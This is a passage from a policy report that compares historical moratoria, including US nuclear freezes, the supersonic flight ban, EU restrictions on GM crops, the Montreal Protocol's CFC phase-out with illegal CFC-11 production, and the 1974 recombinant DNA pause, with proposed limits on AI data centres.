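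China's record supports part of Heninger's claim that a freeze in a leading country holds a technology back everywhere. The world built fewer nuclear plants for a generation, but most of the slowdown outside the United States had local causes, such as slower demand, cheap gas and the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Chinese engineers, who began with designs from France, the United States and Russia, eventually gained the experience that American engineers had lost. China needed decades to catch up in nuclear power, but a rival would not need that long in AI if the United States stopped building data centres, because Chinese companies already train advanced models.

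### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed the phase-out law it had passed in 2003. Cancelling a plant's closing date is much easier for a government than reopening a plant that has closed. Germany's reactors are still closed, and their owners are dismantling them.

Illinois allowed new reactors of up to 300 MW in 2023 and lifted the rest of its ban in early 2026. Governor J. B. Pritzker then called for at least 2 GW of new nuclear capacity, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Understanding Nuclear Moratoriums*. New Jersey lifted its freeze in April, and in July Governor Mikie Sherrill signed a law to buy at least 1,100 MW from new plants, according to World Nuclear News' *New Jersey launches procurement process for new nuclear* (2026).

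In New York, Hochul raised the state's target for new nuclear power from 1 GW to 5 GW in January, six months before she paused data centres. Senator Kevin Parker, a fellow Democrat, wants a two-year moratorium on nuclear projects, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*.

The federal government has made licensing faster. In October the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved construction of the country's first small modular reactor, a 300 MW unit at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and it now lets companies reuse test data from government reactor programmes, as Fletcher (2026) reports in *How The U.S. Is Removing Regulatory Hurdles To Increase Nuclear Power*.

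Data centres are one reason states are reconsidering their bans. The trade body lists AI first among the sources of rising electricity demand behind the change, and President Trump wants to quadruple nuclear output partly to supply data centres, according to the Associated Press' *5 states offer to accept nuclear waste in exchange for help* (2026). Opposition is still strong in places. A study for Hawaii advised the state in December 2025 to keep its moratorium, according to Kaufman's *States Are Lifting Bans On Nuclear Power* (2026).

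There may also be progress on nuclear waste. In July 2026 Tennessee, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Utah and Idaho signed non-binding agreements to take waste in return for federal help with nuclear projects. If one of those sites leads to an approved method of permanent disposal, California's Energy Commission could make its finding. West Virginia also offered sites but withdrew after residents objected, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *America's Nuclear Waste Impasse*.

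## Supersonic flight in the United States and genetically modified crops in Europe

The American states that froze nuclear power could not stop France or China from building reactors. Two other restrictions covered much larger markets. Since 1973 the United States has forbidden civil aircraft to fly faster than sound over its territory, and no airline has carried supersonic passengers since 2003. The European Union (EU) approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still grow very few. Farmers elsewhere, however, plant more than 200 million hectares of them a year.

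### The sonic boom and the vote of 1971

An aircraft that flies faster than sound (above Mach 1, roughly 760 mph at sea level) outruns the pressure waves it creates, which merge into shock waves that people below hear as a sonic boom, a crack like thunder. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays above Mach 1, not only at the moment it "breaks the sound barrier". The physicist William Shurcliff, who led the campaign against supersonic airliners, estimated that the boom covered a strip 40 to 60 miles wide, according to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* On that estimate, one flight from New York to Los Angeles would expose roughly 100,000 square miles to the boom.

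In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, tested how people would live with sonic booms. For six months, supersonic aircraft produced eight booms a day over Oklahoma City. The FAA received more than 5,000 claims for broken windows, cracked walls and other damage. It was encouraged that 73% of residents surveyed said they could accept this many booms indefinitely, but that share had fallen from 91% early in the trial.

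The US government was then paying for the design of a supersonic airliner to compete with the Anglo-French Concorde. Boeing had won the contract, but no manufacturer could afford the development cost alone, and airlines doubted that the plane would make money. On 18 March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215–204 to end the funding, and six days later the Senate voted 51–46 against restoring it, according to American Heritage's *A couple of big mistakes in developing our own SST*. President Nixon had lobbied senators until the vote, and his administration hinted that it might look for private money instead, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST*. No private backer took over the project. Boeing could still legally have built the plane at its own expense, but ending the subsidy was enough to stop it.

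### The 1973 rule and what Concorde could still fly

The FAA's 1973 rule bars civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 in the United States without a special authorisation. The agency explains in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) that it limited speed because researchers could not say how strong a sonic boom the public would accept, and nobody could reliably monitor or control booms in flight. The rule therefore applies even to supersonic flights whose booms never reach the ground. In 1978 the FAA also barred aircraft using US airports from creating booms at sea that reach the coast.

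The US ban on civil supersonic flight over land was easy to enforce, because very few companies could build a supersonic aircraft and everyone under its path would hear a violation. The FAA has issued only four special authorisations, the first in 2003.

Concorde could still use American airports if it slowed down before reaching land. Its flights between London and New York took about three and a half hours, half the usual time. In 1979 and 1980 the American airline Braniff flew Concorde between Washington and Dallas, but it had to stay below the speed of sound, so passengers paid for a cramped cabin and saved almost no time. Other countries also closed their airspace to supersonic flights. Governments reportedly prohibited nearly half of Concorde's planned routes, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2018 report *Supersonic Passenger Flights*.

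### Whether the rule or the cost kept the market empty

Pan Am and TWA, the American airlines that mattered most to Concorde's makers, gave up their options to buy it at the end of January 1973, about two months before the FAA adopted its rule. The timing alone proves little, because the agency had proposed the rule in 1970, but Pan Am's stated reasons are better evidence. It calculated that Concorde would burn two to three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747 and might need fares 20% above first class, according to Time's *Pan Am's Concorde Retreat*. A Concorde with spare parts cost $46 million and carried 108 to 128 people, while a 747 cost $25 million and carried 375, so Concorde was five to six times as expensive per seat. Pan Am was assessing flights such as New York to Paris, which the rule would hardly have affected because they are almost entirely over water.

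The airlines that did fly Concorde also lost money on it. Its makers needed about 150 sales to break even but delivered 14 aircraft, all to the state-owned British Airways and Air France. Although the British and French governments wrote off the development costs, British Airways lost £10.4 million in its first five years of Concorde flights and Air France lost £36.7 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. Once the novelty had worn off, many flights were less than half full.

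The Soviet Union's supersonic Tu-144 carried passengers over land between Moscow and Alma-Ata, in what is now Kazakhstan, but the service ended in 1978 after 55 passenger flights. Its short run is weak evidence about demand, because the aircraft was, in the words of Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*, "cramped, noisy, and unreliable".

The rule may have done more to discourage a successor to Concorde. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours lighter regulation, argues that the ban shrinks the potential market and leaves companies without government contracts unsure of the rules. Aircraft usually get cheaper to build as a factory makes more of them, so a smaller market also means a higher price for each plane. Companies designing supersonic business jets, interviewed for *Commercial Development of Civilian Supersonic Aircraft* (Carioscia, Locke and colleagues, 2019), said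 lifting the ban would add routes and customers. But they named development costs and uncertain demand as their greatest risks, even though they had an interest in blaming the ban.

Technology was also an obstacle. The National Academies' *Commercial Supersonic Technology* (2001) concluded that nobody could yet build a large Mach 2 airliner with little or no boom. Without the rule, airlines could have flown only loud supersonic aircraft over land, and the Oklahoma City results suggest the public would soon have demanded a ban.

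Virgin Group took options on 10 aircraft from the Colorado company Boom in 2016, and Japan Airlines took options on 20 in 2017, both before the ban was repealed. Fuel and purchase costs are enough to explain Concorde's failure, but the ban probably made it harder to finance anything better. It is uncertain how much harder, because no company has had both a good supersonic airliner and permission to fly it over a large, rich country.

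### The reversal since 2025

On 10 February 2025 Boom flew a small test aircraft faster than sound over the United States without an audible boom reaching the ground. The technique, called Mach cutoff, works because sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air above. A shock wave therefore bends upwards as it descends, and if the aircraft is high enough and only slightly faster than sound, the wave turns back before it reaches the surface. The remaining sound is a low rumble, which NASA had measured as about as loud as background street noise.

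In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban by 3 December, according to The National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The agency missed the deadline and published its proposal on 2 July 2026. It would replace the speed limit with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot on the boom's pressure at the surface, about one-eighteenth of what Concorde produced. An operator that showed it could stay under the limit would no longer need permission for each set of flights.

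The ban is still in force. The FAA also has to set limits on take-off and landing noise, and it aims to finish both rules by mid-2027, according to *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026). In July, a bill that would require the FAA to allow boomless flights was waiting for Senate action, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026).

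The change will not allow supersonic flight like Concorde's, since Mach cutoff works only a little above Mach 1, which would save about an hour between New York and Los Angeles. NASA is testing another approach with the X-59, an aircraft whose long nose keeps its shock waves from merging, so that people hear a thump instead of a crack. It first flew faster than sound in June 2026, and NASA has yet to fly it over communities and ask residents what they think, according to AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026). The FAA's proposal would not allow thumps above its limit.

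The 1973 rule barred quiet supersonic flights along with loud ones because it limited speed rather than noise. Laws that limit data centres by megawatts have a similar weakness, since they use a building's power supply as a stand-in for the danger of the AI models inside, which is far harder to measure.

### How Europe stopped approving crops

Most genetically modified crops carry added genes that let the plant survive a weedkiller or produce a substance that kills insects. In the 1990s a company that wanted to sell such a crop in the EU applied to one member country for approval. If other countries objected, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a decision and national governments voted on it.

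The EU approved genetically modified plants in October 1998, then approved no more for over five years. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified products. Together they had enough votes to do so, and the Commission stopped bringing applications to a decision. Because no ban had been passed, opponents of the halt had no law to repeal. The new rules took effect in April 2004, and a month later the Commission approved imports of a modified sweetcorn.

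The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the EU's restrictions on genetically modified crops. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had operated an unofficial moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, which caused "undue delay" in breach of trade rules. It also found that six EU countries had banned particular crops without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe, or whether the EU could require approval before sale.

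The ruling did little for companies that wanted to sell seed to European farmers. In 2009 EU governments voted by a large majority against making Austria and Hungary lift their bans. The EU has approved only one new genetically modified crop for planting since 1998, a starch potato, and a court annulled that approval in 2013. By then its maker, BASF, had withdrawn the potato and announced that it was moving the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina.

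A 2015 law lets each EU country restrict or ban the planting of a genetically modified crop even if the EU has approved it. Governments may cite reasons other than safety, such as land use, farm policy or economic effects, much as California defended its nuclear freeze on economic grounds. Seventeen countries and regions of Belgium and the United Kingdom used the law that year to prevent the planting of modified maize.

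### What Europe grows and what it buys

The figures below are approximate, and most come from groups close to the seed industry.

| Year | Modified crops worldwide (million hectares) | Modified crops in the EU (million hectares) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 28 | 0.02 |
| 2004 | 81 | 0.06 |
| 2013 | 175 | 0.15 |
| 2019 | 190 | 0.11 |
| 2023 | 206 | 0.05 |

The area planted with genetically modified crops worldwide nearly tripled during the years when the EU approved no new ones. In 2023 Europe had about one in every 4,000 hectares of these crops. Almost all of Europe's share was in Spain, where farmers grow an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998.

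Low demand explains part of this. The maize protects against a pest that does little damage in much of northern Europe, so many farmers there had no reason to pay for it. Romania provides the best evidence that the law also mattered. Its farmers planted more than 100,000 hectares of modified soya in 2006 but had to stop when the country joined the EU in 2007, because the EU had never approved that crop for planting.

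Europe kept importing genetically modified crops that it would not grow. It imports about 30 million tonnes of soya beans and soya meal a year, mainly to feed livestock. Most of it comes from Brazil, Argentina and the United States, where nearly all soya is genetically modified. Shops do not have to label meat, milk or eggs from animals fed on modified soya.

The EU has so far regulated gene-edited plants, which have small changes made to their own DNA, under the same rules as other genetically modified organisms. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a law that relaxes these rules and divides the plants into two groups, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. Plants whose few changes could also have come from conventional breeding will count as conventional once officials have verified them, though seed bags must carry a label. Plants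 with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and approval, and countries can still ban farmers from growing them. The law should apply from mid-2028, according to Calea Europeană's *Noi tehnici genomice*.

Edited plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides can't use the easier route. Nearly all the modified crops that farmers plant worldwide have one or both of those traits, so the EU has kept its barriers against the older kind of modified crop even though it has opened its market to a new kind.

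### When closing one market stops a product everywhere

A company will develop a product that is banned in some markets if it expects the remaining markets to repay the cost. Bringing a modified crop to market cost very roughly $140 million around 2010. Boom expected to spend about $6 billion on its airliner, according to Carioscia and colleagues. Seed companies could earn back their money without selling to European farmers, because the United States, Brazil, Argentina, Canada and India grew about 90% of the world's modified crops in 2019. An airliner needs hundreds of buyers, and those buyers need enough routes where the plane can use its speed. A ban on supersonic flight over one large country removes some of those routes, which makes the plane less useful to airlines everywhere.

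Pan Am's calculations count against this explanation for supersonic flight, because Concorde looked like a bad purchase even on an open ocean route. Many other countries also had bans, so the case cannot show what the United States could have done by itself.

Wheat is evidence against the claim that modified crops simply went elsewhere, because buyers' objections kept it out of the fields for years in exporting countries where growing it was, or could easily have become, legal. In 2004 the seed company Monsanto shelved a weedkiller-resistant wheat developed for North America. Farmers there feared that customers in Europe and Japan would refuse their whole harvest, though Monsanto also cited the shrinking area of spring wheat. Argentina approved another modified wheat in 2020 but held back sales until Brazil, its largest customer, agreed to import it.

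The size of the closed market therefore matters less than whether the closure also affects purchases. Europe restricted the planting of modified soya but kept buying the beans, so its rules moved production abroad. Wheat importers threatened to stop buying, which affected farmers in countries where European law had no force.

Seeds are also easy to copy. A court blocked modified soya in Brazil in 1998, but farmers in the south planted seed smuggled from Argentina and saved part of each harvest to sow again. By 2003 they were growing so much that the government legalised the crop's sale. A frontier AI model is as easy to copy as seed, though it is expensive to develop, as Concorde was, and Concorde could not have been smuggled.

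An American freeze on new AI data centres would work like Europe's crop rules, restricting production at home but not imports. Americans could still buy AI services from data centres abroad, and their payments would help finance the sites built there instead. A law that also banned selling those services to Americans would threaten developers' income wherever they built. It would also affect many more people than a construction freeze, including those who oppose a data centre near their home but use AI at work.

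## The phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, limited what each country used as well as what it made, and it barred trade with countries that stayed out. Europe, by contrast, restricted the planting of modified crops but kept buying them, so farmers elsewhere grew them instead. Every country has since joined the protocol, and they have phased out nearly 99% of the banned chemicals, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The treaty is the strongest evidence that law can end the use of a technology worldwide.

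### How chlorofluorocarbons damage ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Chemists working for General Motors developed them around 1930 as a refrigerant that would neither burn nor poison people. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans, air conditioners and insulating foam, and used them to clean electronic parts.

The two most common chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), CFC-11 and CFC-12, are so stable that they last 50 to 100 years, long enough to drift up to the ozone layer, 15 to 30 km above the ground. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, and it absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. At that height the same light breaks chlorine atoms off the CFCs. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. When the chlorine then meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms join, and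 the chlorine is free to react with more ozone. A single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

Damage to the ozone layer is worst over Antarctica in spring. According to NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, winds circling the continent trap very cold air, where thin clouds form and speed up the destruction of ozone.

### From a theory to a treaty

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) damage the ozone layer. Spray cans then accounted for more than half of American CFC use, and many shoppers stopped buying them. The household-products company S. C. Johnson gave up CFCs in 1975. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most aerosols, with exceptions for products such as asthma inhalers, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans.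 Manufacturers switched easily because propane and butane also work as propellants and cost less.

World production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell from roughly 810,000 tonnes in 1974 to about 610,000 in 1982. It then rose to about 800,000 tonnes in 1987, as companies sold more car air conditioners, foam and cleaning solvents. European companies also kept making CFC sprays. The aerosol bans still had a large effect, since production had been growing by about 10% a year before 1974. But they covered one use in a few countries, and growth in other uses had cancelled nearly all of the reduction by 1987.

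In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to limit CFC production for all uses. Producers and their customers formed a lobby group to oppose it, and the Reagan administration let the proposal drop.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. Nobody had predicted this, and models of the time forecast a loss of only a few per cent over many decades. Ozone loss had begun long before anyone looked for it. Simulations in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* show an ozone decline in the upper stratosphere between 1950 and 1964 about 11 times larger than natural variation would explain.

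Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the treaty in Montreal on 16 September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic hole. Research aircraft were still flying through the hole that month, and their measurements, which pointed to chlorine, were released two weeks after the signing.

### How the Montreal Protocol works

The 1987 treaty covered five CFCs and halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Rich countries had to hold CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels from mid-1989 and halve them by mid-1998. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to the start of 1996.

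The treaty calculates a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Officials therefore need figures only from a few factories and from customs, and don't have to count refrigerators or spray cans. From 1993 a country could no longer subtract exports to countries outside the treaty, according to the text in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), East Germany's law gazette. Any CFCs it sold to those countries therefore counted against its own allowance.

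Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty from 1 January 1990, a year after it took effect, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* sets out. A later step extended the ban to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country that stayed out could still make CFCs, but it would lose its best export markets and find it harder to buy the chemicals it did not make. South Korea, which exported cars and electronics, joined in 1992.

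The trade rules did not cover products made with CFCs that no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. Governments considered banning trade in these products but dropped the idea, largely because customs officers could not have distinguished them from products made without CFCs. A country that tried to bar AI services from foreign data centres would have a similar problem, because a model's answer does not show where it was computed.

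Poorer countries that used little of these chemicals received ten extra years to meet each limit, and their deadline for phasing out CFCs became 2010. China and India still refused to sign in 1987, because they would have had to pay for costlier chemicals to solve a problem that rich countries had caused. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion, which it spends through three UN agencies and the World Bank, according to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*. Some of the money went directly to producers. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay $150 million to close China's CFC industry.

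Members may exempt a use as essential if it is necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and no acceptable alternative exists. Asthma inhalers were the main example, and companies sold the last CFC inhalers in the United States in 2013. Governments granted these exemptions for limited amounts and periods, so a company that wanted to keep one had to show repeatedly that it still had no alternative.

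Panels of scientists and engineers report to the members of the Montreal Protocol every three or four years. If the evidence shows greater damage, members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every member without further ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. These procedures allowed governments to sign a weak treaty in 1987 and strengthen it within five years.

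### Whether substitutes or limits came first

The number of CFC producers was small throughout, though published counts differ by a few companies.

| Year | Producers | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Six US companies, about 20 worldwide outside the communist countries | Propane, butane and pumps for sprays |
| 1987 | Five US companies, still about 20 worldwide | The same for sprays, and an existing refrigerant for some air conditioners. Nothing ready for refrigerators, car air conditioners or most solvents |
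| 1990 | The same companies, preparing to close | First factories for HFC-134a, a refrigerant without chlorine, and new cleaning methods for electronics |
| 1996 | Production ending in rich countries, continuing in Russia, China, India and a few others | HFC-134a in new cars and refrigerators, other chemicals or water for most remaining uses |
| 2010 | None allowed, apart from exemptions | Replacements for nearly every use |

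Cheaper substitutes for CFC spray cans were already on sale before the 1978 ban, so the ban mostly sped up a change that shoppers had begun. It cost industry little, but that is a poor guide to the cost of banning something without a cheap replacement.

Chemists had known for decades about HFC-134a, a possible substitute for the refrigerant CFC-12, but nobody had built a factory to make it or tested whether it was safe to breathe. DuPont, which made about half of American CFCs and a quarter of the world's, had paid for research on substitutes in the 1970s. It stopped most of that work around 1981, when the threat of regulation faded. In 1986 it said that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if rules or prices gave customers a reason to buy them. HFC-134a would cost several times as much as CFC-12, so without a limit on CFCs no car maker would have wanted it for air conditioners.

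DuPont endorsed international limits in September 1986, a year before the treaty. American producers expected their own government to regulate them anyway and wanted European competitors to face the same rules. DuPont also had more to gain than most from a market for new, patented chemicals. But it supported only a limit on growth. As late as 4 March 1988, its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. On 24 March, nine days after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, DuPont announced that it would phase them out.

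More than a dozen producers then shared the cost of toxicity tests, and the first HFC-134a factories opened around 1990. Electronics companies, which had called CFC solvents irreplaceable, found that they could clean circuit boards with water or with solvents made from citrus peel, or solder them so that they needed no cleaning. The limits led companies to develop most of the substitutes, which was possible because the chemistry was feasible. DuPont's confidence that it could replace CFCs also made it much easier for the company to support the treaty.

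Three features of this case will be hard to repeat with AI.

CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company could sell the replacement, HFC-134a, to the same customers. Training and running large models is nearly the whole business of a company such as Anthropic. Governments also stood to gain from acting on CFCs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to Americans, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, would be more than 100 times the costs. Governments have not agreed on any such figure for slowing AI. The treaty changed how cooling, foam and sprays were made without requiring anyone to give them up, and people hardly noticed. AI developers have no comparable substitute, although algorithmic progress would gradually fill part of the gap.

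Some of the substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) such as HFC-134a, do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to cut them too.

### Illegal CFC-11 after 2012

Smugglers brought CFCs, many of them from Russia, into the United States in the 1990s to avoid a heavy tax and then the ban. The most serious breach came later and involved the foam ingredient CFC-11. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) showed that someone was probably making the chemical again.

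Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006. Old foam and equipment still leaked the gas, but the amount left in them was shrinking, so the concentration in the air should have fallen faster every year. It fell at a steady 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012, then at about half that rate. As the decline slowed, the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50%, which suggested a new source in the north. From 2013, air samples high in CFC-11 at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii also began to contain more of the industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts.

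Montzka and colleagues estimated from these measurements that CFC-11 emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, from about 54,000 to 67,000. They then tested other explanations. Changes in the circulation of the upper air could account for up to half of the increase, but simulations with constant emissions could not reproduce the wider gap in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres. Demolished buildings release CFC-11 from old foam, but those emissions would have risen first in rich countries, and US emissions were falling, which left unreported production as the remaining explanation.

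Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, combined frequent measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of how winds carry the gas. They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise in emissions. The source of the rest is unknown because few stations elsewhere are close enough to likely emitters.

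The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among Chinese foam makers in 2018 (*New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*). CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives, some of which China was starting to restrict under the same treaty. Chinese officials reported arrests, seizures and factory demolitions, according to a press release on idw, a German science news service. But their inspections found far less of the chemical than the air measurements implied.

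Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000, about the level before the rise, according to NOAA (2021). According to CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, Montzka called the episode "a major test of the Montreal Protocol", which the protocol appeared to have passed. Exposure may not fully explain the fall, because emissions of two related chemicals from eastern China fell one to two years before those of CFC-11. This suggests that some illegal production had stopped before the 2018 findings appeared. Foam made with the illegal CFC-11 may also hold up to 112,000 tonnes of it, which will leak out for decades.

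At its height, the extra CFC-11 was only about 5% of the late-1980s peak in emissions. Unlike the chemical weapons treaty, the ozone treaty has no inspectors of its own, so its members had to rely on scientists who were measuring the air for other reasons. The scientists took about five years to notice the rise and another year to locate it. They succeeded because CFC-11 lasts for decades and winds carry it to their stations, but AI training leaves no such trace.

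### When the ozone layer will recover

Levels of ozone-destroying chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way back to where they stood before the ozone hole appeared, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) by the World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency. The agency also cites the scientific panel's 2022 assessment, according to which ozone should return to 1980 levels under current policies by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Researchers now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

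In 2026 the ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records, averaging about 25 million square kilometres, because of unusually strong winds around Antarctica. It would have been roughly 3 to 5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had still been at their 2000 level. NOAA still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

An exemption in the treaty may delay recovery. Companies can still make ozone-destroying chemicals as feedstocks, raw materials that they turn into something else, such as HFCs and some plastics. Negotiators assumed that about 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline. Instead, feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now escapes, according to Down To Earth. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates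 that, if this continues, recovery outside the polar regions will come about seven years later. Down To Earth gives the new date as about 2073. The WMO's date of 2040 is much earlier, probably because the WMO tracks ozone itself and the study tracks the chemicals that destroy it.

Susan Solomon, who co-wrote the study, told MIT that feedstocks are "a bug in the system" and almost the only remaining reason to make these chemicals. The feedstock exemption also makes cheating harder to detect. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* reports, from air samples, that factories in the region released about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, an ingredient of CFCs, in 2021 and 2022. Governments had banned its use as a solvent by 2010 but still allow it as a feedstock, so the measurements alone cannot show whether the emissions came from legal leaks or illegal use.

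## Moratoria on genetic and biological research

A forbidden experiment may need only one laboratory, and outsiders may never learn of it, whereas the ozone treaty controls chemicals that factories make by the tonne and scientists can measure in the air. Biologists and governments have nonetheless tried to restrict four kinds of research. The entries in this table are rough judgements.

| Research | Who paid | Who could do it | Money to be made by breaking the rule |
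|---|---|---|---|
| Joining DNA from different organisms (1974) | Mostly governments | Dozens of laboratories, soon hundreds | Little at first, a great deal within a few years |
| Cloning people | Private backers | A few teams with monkeys, nobody yet with people | Some, from few customers |
| Editing embryos that will be born | One scientist's own funds, later investors | Many fertility clinics, with a gene-editing specialist | Possibly a great deal |
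| Making viruses more dangerous | Mostly governments | A small number of high-security laboratories | Almost none |

### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University joined DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, to genes from a bacterium. He had planned to put the result into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, but stopped when colleagues warned that it might spread to people. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had a method simple enough for many laboratories to copy.

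In April 1974 Berg met seven other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They wrote an open letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off experiments with DNA from animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Other recombinant DNA work could continue.

Many scientists protested when the letter came out in July, yet the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this judgement rests on the lack of any known breach. It is still plausible, because the pause covered few experiments and lasted about seven months, and its backers were leaders in the field whose opinions mattered when others applied for grants and jobs.

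In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would require better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They kept a few experiments off limits, such as copying genes from the most dangerous germs.

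The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1 (an ordinary laboratory) to P4 (a sealed one), and forbade some experiments. The guidelines were a condition of funding, so a university that broke them could lose its grants, but a privately funded company could ignore them. NIH began to relax them in 1978, as years of experiments caused no known harm. They still bind institutions that take NIH money (NIH, 2026), but NIH now wants to replace them with a policy covering all biological hazards (NIH's *Request for Comment*, 2026).

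The commercial value of the research became clear soon after the pause. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, and the patents eventually earned about $255 million. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in April 1976. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing others to copy the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Scientists might have found a longer moratorium much harder to keep once insulin was within reach.

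### Cambridge's own moratorium

A local newspaper's report that Harvard planned to build a special laboratory for the riskier experiments alarmed residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT are. The city council held a crowded hearing on 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines. Two weeks later the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later added three months and asked a board of citizens to recommend a policy, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

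The board, whose members included a nurse, a doctor and a former councillor, recommended letting the research continue under stricter rules than NIH's. In February 1977 the council agreed unanimously, and even Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, voted in favour (The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*). The resulting ordinance made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, whoever paid for the work. It also required each institution to write a manual of its procedures, according to the text published by the Cambridge City Council.

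The moratorium delayed little research, because Harvard had not yet built its laboratory and scientists could still do the less risky experiments. It mainly gave Cambridge time to write rules. When companies wanted to make products with recombinant DNA, the council asked the same board to study manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The city then adopted rules for companies too and became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology. Companies may have liked knowing what the city would allow, though they also came for the universities.

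### Cloning people

In 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's cell. They had removed the nucleus, which holds most of a cell's DNA, from a sheep's egg, fused the egg with a cell from another sheep's udder, and placed the embryo in a surrogate mother. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts.

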